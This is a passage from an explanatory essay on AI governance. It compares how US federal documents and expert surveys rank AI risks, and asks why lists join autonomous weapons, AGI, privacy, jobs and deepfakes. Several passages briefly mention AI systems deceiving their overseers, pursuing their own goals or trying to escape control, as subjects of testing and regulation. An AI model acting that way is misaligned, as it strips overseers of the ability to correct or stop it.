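Hung and colleagues took their scores from a larger project that covers state, foreign and private documents as well as federal ones. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues introduced the project in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (October 2025), with more than 950 documents. CSET reports that the researchers chose a model by comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They extended the mapping to more than 1,000 documents in April 2026, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

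Privacy is among the five most covered risks in the larger mapping, along with security flaws in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable AI and lack of transparency, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project. In the federal documents, privacy ranks fifth, with competitive dynamics above it and lack of transparency just below. Worry or enthusiasm about a race is apparently more typical of the US government than of the other governments and organizations in the collection.

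The ranking has changed with the method. In the 2025 pilot, the top three risks were governance failure, security flaws and transparency, and privacy was not among them. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a summary of the April update by learnbydoingwithsteven, says the researchers later replaced a five-point scale with the current three-point one and rewrote the model's instructions to make it less overconfident. A difference of one or two places between risks therefore means little. The gap between privacy, with 184 federal mentions, and AI pursuing its own goals, with 38, is much harder to attribute to method.

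### What experts consider most severe

Hung and colleagues compare the documents with expert opinion only by sector. They take experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is to each risk, convert them to a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. Finance, for example, scores 1 for vulnerability to fraud, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the difference is 0.8. This example depends on the same doubtful label. Across all 24 risks, finance has the largest mismatch of any sector on this measure. But banks already operate under many general laws, and the researchers warn that their scores do not measure gaps in regulation.

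*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the survey that supplied those ratings, also ranks the risks themselves. It questioned 272 experts between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to what they expected by 2030 if nobody took additional measures.

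The table sets the five risks with the highest average severity beside the federal documents.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Breadth in federal documents | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 36.7% | 16.3% |
| Weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 16.4% (or 23.4%) | 42.9% (or 38.8%) |
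| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 13.3% | 27.5% |

The order within this table means little, because the averages are almost equal and the uncertainty is large. For weapons, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of catastrophe runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. But the gap between expert concern about concentration of power and federal coverage of it is too large to dismiss. Experts consider it about as severe as weapons, yet only 21 federal documents mention it, and only one discusses it in detail.

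AI pursuing its own goals is not in the top five, but experts still take it seriously. Saeri and colleagues also asked them to estimate the chance of catastrophe if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For AI pursuing its own goals, the estimate fell by 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% without such efforts. For inequality and unemployment, it was still 11% with them. Experts therefore consider the two least covered risks in the first table quite dangerous.

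Privacy and fraud get more federal attention than AI weapons or artificial general intelligence but were not among the experts' top five risks. Officials still have reason to work on them, because people already suffer from privacy violations and fraud, and legislators are familiar with privacy laws. Attention also shouldn't be strictly proportional to severity, since one good law may do more to reduce a risk than fifty bills that mention it.

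The survey's definition of catastrophe makes its percentages harder to interpret. It counts more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. A million deaths is far above California's threshold and far below Grey and Segerie's. The survey's thresholds also aren't equivalent to each other. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths at least a hundred times worse than a $100 billion loss. Two risks with the same chance of "catastrophe" may therefore threaten harms of very different sizes.

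The experts may also be too pessimistic. Most specialize in AI risk, and people worried about a subject are more likely to study it and to answer a survey about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge earlier research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records did.

The experts did not agree on priorities, so a government that wanted to follow their opinion would have to choose among them. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, weapons and mass harm was the most common choice, but only 26.8% included it.

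They agreed more on who should act, and for most risks they gave the main responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI, although users and the public are the most exposed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because a company that slows down for safety bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit.

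### What the counts leave out

A bill that nobody voted on counts as much as a law in force, which matters because most AI bills fail. In the larger mapping, only 44% of the documents written as binding law were in force, while 43% were defunct and 12% were still proposals, according to learnbydoingwithsteven. The counts for the 684 federal documents therefore measure which risks officials wrote about, including in many rules they never adopted.

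The counts aren't weighted by importance either. A section of a flood-forecasting act that lists AI as a possible research topic for hydrology fellowships counts as much as a major executive order. AGORA also enters some long laws section by section, so a single defense act could count many times. This may inflate the figures for national security, although secret documents are missing.

The mapping also omits general laws, such as those against discrimination in hiring, unless they have provisions tailored to AI. This may partly explain the low figure for employment. It is a weaker explanation for the low figure on AI pursuing its own goals, since few older laws deal with anything similar.

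The collection is also mostly American and in English, so even the larger mapping is weak evidence of how other governments rank the risks. The federal study stops in January 2026, so it leaves out Senator Slotkin's bill on autonomous weapons, the June order on testing frontier models and the September bill to ban superintelligence, all of which would probably raise the counts for weapons or loss of control.

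The language model's errors matter most for rare risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to flag coverage where there is none, especially in documents that use governance vocabulary. Suppose it wrongly flagged 2% of the documents that don't cover AI pursuing its own goals. That would be about 13 documents, or a third of the 38 it flagged for that risk. At the same error rate, it would wrongly flag about ten documents for privacy, only a twentieth of the privacy total. The true difference between the two risks could be even larger than the table suggests. A systematic check of the model's accuracy was still under way when the MIT AI Risk Initiative described the project's 2026 version.

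The "governance failure" category is too unreliable to use. It means that rules and oversight fail to keep up with AI, but the model often applied it to documents that only set up rules and oversight. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns readers not to conclude that this is one of the most covered risks. Hung and colleagues nevertheless report it in 267 federal documents, which would make it the second most common.

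Even an accurate score of 3 measures how much detail a document contains, not how well it protects anyone. A one-sentence ban on autonomous weapons might score only 2, while a page of instructions on committee meetings and reports could score 3 even if it changed nothing.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) uses a scale that comes closer to measuring protection. It scores 21 laws, company policies and other instruments on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average was 0.64, below the score for merely mentioning a risk. Only 2% of the roughly 600 scores were 3s, nearly all of them for the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. The scores are one person's judgments about selected texts, and Franklin notes that a 3 does not make a policy good or effective. Some of the AI Act's 3s were for conformity assessments, the checks a high-risk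 system must pass before sale, and the EU has since postponed those rules.

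## Why weapons and AGI share a list with privacy, jobs and deepfakes

Franklin's scores distinguish between mentioning a risk and acting on it. The table applies the same distinction to eight cases, from the UN talks to the federal documents.

| Case | Risks named | Risks given binding duties | Who decides | What is exempt or left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN talks | Autonomous weapons | None beyond the existing laws of war | 128 states, by consensus | AI that only recommends targets; policing |
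| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, a model that refuses orders | The first two, by contract, until the Pentagon objected | The Pentagon, with review by courts | Strikes that an officer approves |
| Public warnings | Autonomous weapons in 2015; later propaganda, jobs, loss of control and extinction | None | Nobody, since signatories can only ask | Nothing formally |
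| Senate hearings and Congress | Jobs, deepfakes, privacy, AI-assisted weapon-making, loss of control; autonomous weapons briefly | Sexual deepfakes | Congress | Most companies that develop AI models |
| AI summits | Bias, privacy, deceptive content, AI-assisted weapon-making, loss of control | None | Governments that choose to sign | Military AI |
| EU AI Act | Bias, privacy, deepfakes, AI-assisted weapon-making, loss of control | All of these, though rules on biased hiring software wait until December 2027 | EU legislators, then the AI Office and national authorities | Military, defense and national security uses |
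| State laws on catastrophic risk | AI-assisted weapon-making, cyberattacks, loss of control | The same three | State legislators and governors | Lawful federal activity; smaller developers, for most duties |
| US federal documents | 24 kinds, with privacy far ahead of jobs and loss of control | Varies, since many of the bills never passed | Congress, the president and agencies | Secret documents and general laws, which the mapping omits |

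Loss of control is the most speculative risk in the table, yet developers have binding duties on it in Europe and California, and will in New York from January. Autonomous weapons already exist, but the only specific limit on them in the table was a supplier's contract term. Nobody has a duty to prevent job losses. So lawmakers have not started with the best-documented risks. They have found it easier to put duties on a few large AI companies, which had already promised much of the same testing, than on armies or every employer. This helps to explain the third column, but not why people name such different risks together.

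### The list before ChatGPT

Researchers and campaigners were combining these risks years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *AI Policy Challenges* (Davey, 2018), a Future of Life Institute page, introduces ten areas of concern. Job losses are third, surveillance and privacy fifth, and manipulation, including fake videos, seventh. Autonomous weapons share the ninth area, national security, with cyberattacks, and AGI is last. The page is dated July 17, 2018, but it mentions the EU's September 2022 proposal on AI liability, so someone has edited it since, and the current wording may be newer than ChatGPT.

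Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* is firmer evidence that the main items were already grouped together before ChatGPT. Its first full version dates from August 27, 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release. Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, covered job losses, surveillance, political influence campaigns, autonomous weapons and superhuman AI that does not share human values. The agenda refers readers to the Future of Life Institute's policy pages and recommends a February 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which discussed manipulated videos and drone attacks.

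Dafoe's agenda is about extreme risks, and it includes more familiar problems largely because they could lead to something worse. Surveillance could help a dictator find opponents, and autonomous weapons could let the dictator repress them without the consent of military officers. Mass unemployment could weaken democracy. Dafoe also wrote that many near-term security problems look like "'lite' versions" of later ones, so solving them might provide a foundation for solving the harder ones.

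Omaar and Castro (2024) used a similar list for nearly the opposite purpose in *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes broad AI regulation. They sorted 28 concerns by the response they thought each needed. Only four, including government surveillance and fraud, called for regulation specific to AI. Six called for general laws, 13 for measures other than regulation, such as research funding, and five for nothing new.

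| Risk | Davey | Dafoe | Omaar and Castro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Retraining and social security | A source of inequality and political instability | No new policy for mass unemployment; help for displaced workers |
| Privacy | Surveillance, policing and data laws | Surveillance as a tool of dictatorship | Six concerns, mostly for general laws |
| Deepfakes | Fake videos as a threat to democracy | Political influence campaigns | General laws on sexual images, elections and use of a person's likeness |
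| Autonomous weapons | Under national security | A near-term danger and a tool of repression | No entry |
| AI-assisted weapon-making | AGI combined with biological and other weapons | "Novel destructive capabilities" that could tempt a state into war | Two concerns about biological weapons |
| AGI | Last item, with a risk of extinction | The main reason for the agenda | An institute to look for signs of it |

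The meaning of "weapons" changes across the table. Davey and Dafoe both clearly included autonomous weapons, but Omaar and Castro omitted them and worried instead about biological weapons, which they put under "catastrophic scenarios" with superintelligence and AI's use of electricity. California's legislators made much the same substitution in their laws on catastrophic risk.

### Two theories of how issues reach officials

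In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed that officials take up an issue when three things that usually develop separately come together: a recognized problem, a workable solution from specialists, and the right political conditions. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, explains that such moments are brief and that "policy entrepreneurs" such as lobbyists or academics try to exploit them. The EU's ban on AI for sexual deepfakes fits this account well. The Grok scandal gave legislators a problem with identifiable victims. Filters and refusal training offered a solution, and the EU was already amending the AI Act.

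No solution to job losses has enough support. Signé cites a 2024 study in which Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media influenced Congress's agenda when people discussed the economy but not when they discussed ethics. Congress has apparently noticed the public's worry about work, but senators who agree that AI threatens jobs can still disagree about whether to tax automation, pay for retraining or wait.

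An issue that reaches the agenda still needs a majority to become law. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, describe a later extension of Kingdon's theory in which political leaders assemble that majority through concessions, package deals and manipulation. Senator Rounds's proposal for a committee on AGI became law this way, as part of the annual defense act. A weakness of the theory is that almost any law, once passed, seems to have had a problem, a solution and favorable politics. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg acknowledge the old criticism that researchers used the theory to tell stories rather than test hypotheses, though they think better methods now exist.

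Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones put more weight on venues, the institutions with jurisdiction over an issue. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (2010, first published in 1993), they argue that policy depends on both the venue and how people portray the issue. Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011), a textbook chapter on their theory, describes how a few officials and interest groups can control an issue for decades by making it seem technical and dull. Groups they exclude go "venue shopping", looking for a court, legislature or other body that will see the problem differently. If they succeed, policy can change suddenly after years of stability.

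Baumgartner and Jones give the example of tobacco in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*. Mississippi's attorney general promoted new legal theories against the industry, others copied them, and the companies eventually agreed to pay hundreds of billions of dollars. State laws on AI have spread in a similar way, though on a much smaller scale. Technology companies also sought a more favorable venue when they asked Washington to override the states.

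A new venue helps campaigners only if it has power. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons won easily in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, but the talks remained in a body where Russia could block them. Baumgartner and Jones developed their theory from American politics, where a group that loses in Congress can still try 50 states and the courts. Treaty campaigners have fewer and weaker alternatives.

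### A broad word and a flexible remit

The simplest explanation for the mixed list is that people use "AI" for unrelated technologies. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, note that on social media alone it can mean the algorithm that arranges a feed, an automated account posing as a person, or a subject people post about. They add that entrepreneurs and journalists use the term to attract attention, and that using it so broadly may make it less informative. The Senate hearings support this explanation, since senators could discuss biological weapons and a country music playlist on the same afternoon under the title "Oversight of AI".

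The UN talks are evidence against the idea that these risks share a list because "AI" is a broad word. Diplomats there define an autonomous weapon by what it does, whether or not it contains much AI. The broad word also can't explain which items people choose, since spam filters and chess programs are AI too, but nobody lists them with nerve agents.

Which risks appear on a list may depend on the remit of whoever draws it up. This explanation fits autonomous weapons at the UN, where discussions stopped covering policing once the subject moved from a human rights body to a forum on the laws of war. It fits poorly with the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, whose members asked about extinction and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

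A body's remit seems to matter more when it writes rules than when it holds hearings. Blumenthal and Hawley could ask witnesses about almost anything, but their bill on advanced AI went to a different committee. Adding a topic to a hearing is easy because it commits nobody to act on it, whereas adding it to a bill creates opponents and requires someone to draft a definition.

### Coalitions and copied lists

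Campaigners have another reason to lengthen their lists, since each item may attract supporters who care about little else. The pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence both combined threats to jobs with loss of control, and Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the 2025 statement.

At the AI summits, by contrast, far more countries signed in New Delhi than at Bletchley Park, while the risks almost disappeared from the text. Part of the increase is because more governments attended the later summits. But governments, unlike private citizens signing an open letter, also have to consider what a declaration might later oblige them to do, so a drafter who wants more of them to sign has a reason to remove items.

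Authors may also copy earlier lists. Similar lists are weak evidence of copying, because people who study the same technology may independently notice the same dangers. Shared wording is better evidence. New York's law on catastrophic risk borrows heavily from California's, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act shares a phrase with the Bletchley declaration. People can also carry ideas between documents. Dafoe acknowledged Dario Amodei and Helen Toner in the 2018 agenda, and both later testified to the Senate subcommittee.

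Copying is less common when it has consequences. The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice chose four risks that every company must examine, rather than simply copying the preamble's long list. Omaar and Castro based their catalogue on a review of the literature and of AI regulation, and still left out autonomous weapons. Copying can explain why a list keeps reappearing, but not who first decided that its items belonged together.

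### Shared remedies and company interests

Listing risks together makes more sense if one measure would reduce several of them. Signé quotes an older theory that organizations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", and testing models before release is such a solution. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can use much the same procedure to check whether a model helps with nerve agents, helps with cyberattacks or tries to escape control. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) assumes such overlap. Its tool for comparing AI policies scores each policy separately on safety, national security, civil rights, competition and industrial policy, because one policy may serve several of these goals.

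But the overlap covers only part of the list. Altman told the Senate that fake pictures should be handled with labels rather than licenses. Safety tests don't protect jobs either, since a model that passes every test may replace more workers than one that fails.

"Human control" seems to apply to more items, but it requires different things for each. For hiring software, it means a manager has the time and authority to overrule a ranking. For an armed drone, it may mean someone can call off the attack. For a very advanced model, it means people can still correct or stop a system that may be trying to deceive them. An employer can meet the first requirement by training staff, but there is no reliable evidence that current techniques would be adequate for the last. A politician who promises human control of all three may not notice that control of the advanced model is much harder to achieve.

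Some critics think companies promote the list, or at least its distant items, because it suits them. Signé summarizes work by Khanal and colleagues (2025), who call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs". These companies can draw attention to one problem rather than another, present their own products as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. Carvão and colleagues, drawing on the economist George Stigler, add that an industry can influence its regulators without bribery, because officials depend on it for expertise and many move between government and industry jobs.

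Altman's proposal to license future models, rather than OpenAI's existing products, fits this explanation. OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 counts against it, because that bill concerned the catastrophic risks that companies supposedly like to talk about. A company that wanted to distract officials from deepfakes would also prefer a list that omitted them. Company interests may therefore explain why some lists emphasize distant risks, but they are a poor explanation for why lists mix distant risks with present ones. Dafoe had already combined the two in his agenda while working at a university, although Amodei, who advised on it, was then at OpenAI.

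These risks probably share a list mainly because "AI" is a broad term and adding an item to a speech, letter or hearing takes little effort. Coalitions give campaigners a reason to keep adding items, and the list persists because people copy it. Regulators' remits and the remedies for each risk matter more once someone drafts a rule, which is when the list is usually split up.

### Is it a good idea to combine them?

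Defenders of a combined list can point out that few people understand large models, so separate agencies for each risk would compete for the same engineers. The EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute each work on both AI-made sexual images and loss of control. Dafoe also argues that governments should build the principles and institutions they will need for advanced AI while the stakes are "relatively low", because they will find it harder to agree once one of them is winning. An office that had spent years handling reports of AI fraud would at least have staff, procedures and contacts when it received its first report of an escaped model.

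Routine work could displace work on rare and severe risks in a combined agency. An office that gets thousands of complaints about fake images and none about loss of control will be under pressure to move staff to the complaints. A combined agency therefore needs a protected budget for rare and severe risks.

Building coalitions is a weaker reason to cover these risks in one law. Warnings about extinction do not seem to make the public care less about present harms, so campaigners can probably raise both. But one unpopular part can make a combined bill fail, which is why California's performers were better off with separate bills in 2024.

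Critics object that a mixed list obscures how much the evidence for each risk differs. Victims of sexual deepfakes can testify, while the case for loss of control rests on tests, forecasts and theory. A senator who mentions both in one sentence gives listeners no reason to believe one more than the other. Omaar and Castro avoid this by assessing each concern separately. They call the risk from superintelligence "hypothetical" and compare it to the possibility of hostile aliens, which has not paralyzed policy on space exploration.

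The comparison with aliens is poor because companies are trying to build AGI. Evaluators can test whether a model deceives its overseers, and companies can measure how much of their research is already done by AI. Judging each concern separately also doesn't prevent mistakes. In 2024 Omaar and Castro quoted an article that likened a chatbot's help with biological weapons to helping someone step over a curb. A year later, several developers were worried enough about such help to add safeguards. Because these judgments can become outdated, an assessment of AI risk should include its date and a plan for revising it.

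A more serious objection is that the list obscures the military exemption. If a minister promises action on privacy, deepfakes and AI weapons, and parliament then passes a comprehensive AI law, voters could reasonably conclude that the law covers armed drones, which the EU's does not. The ambiguous word "weapons" makes this mistake easier, because officials can truthfully say they have acted on AI weapons when they have only regulated chatbots that might help someone make a virus. Anyone who publishes such a list can easily remedy this by stating which law, if any, applies to each item.

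Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, makes a different criticism, that regulators treat each risk as a fixed property of a system when many harms come from interactions among technologies, companies and the rules themselves. A rule may then move a harm somewhere less visible instead of removing it. This criticism applies to separate laws as much as to lists. Dafoe's dictator is a good example of such an interaction, since surveillance, autonomous weapons and automation would be far more useful to a dictator together than apart. A privacy regulator, an arms negotiator and a labor ministry could each find its own part of the problem tolerable.

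Paz recommends mapping how the parts interact and simulating a rule's effects before adopting it. The argument is mostly theoretical. A law still has to specify what a particular company or official must do, and it is hard to fine anyone for an interaction. Still, officials who consider the risks together are more likely to notice such interactions than officials who never meet, so this criticism supports a joint list as long as someone is responsible for studying the connections.

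### Sorting risks by when they arrive

Many people sort the risks on the list by time frame. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports a version by Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. Rus put privacy breaches, misinformation and cyberattacks in the short term, effects on jobs and the erosion of expertise in the medium term, and climate impacts and a possible loss of human agency in the long term. This approach includes everyone's concerns without dismissing any as imaginary.

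AI's progress has made the order less reliable. The British government now warns that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, while any effect on total employment was still unclear in early 2026. A "long-term" risk could therefore arrive before a "medium-term" one has fully developed. Autonomous weapons, which Rus's list does not include, would be hard to place because one such weapon, the Harpy, is decades old, but the cheap mass attacks that Russell fears have not happened.

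Even if officials correctly forecast when a harm will arrive, they still have to decide when to start work on it. Carvão and colleagues cite a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's development, governments can still change its course but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is so widespread that changing it is expensive. If a harm might be irreversible, governments that wait for clear evidence could act too late.

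Officials also need much longer to produce some rules than others. The EU's ban on AI for sexual deepfakes took effect about 11 months after the Grok scandal. Its rules for hiring software will take effect more than six and a half years after they were first proposed, if there are no further delays. In 2013, governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons at the CCW, and they still have no treaty. If a dangerous model arrived in 2032 and controlling it required a treaty that took ten years to negotiate, governments should have started in 2022, when many of them would have classed the problem as "long term". It would make more sense to sort risks by how long a response takes and to begin the slowest responses first, even if the harm is further away.

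But early rules may address the wrong technology, as the EU found when ChatGPT appeared the year after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Governments can reduce this problem by starting with work that would be useful under several forecasts, such as training people to test models, setting up ways to report incidents and staying in contact with rival governments. They can leave more of the details, such as computing-power thresholds, until they know more about the systems.
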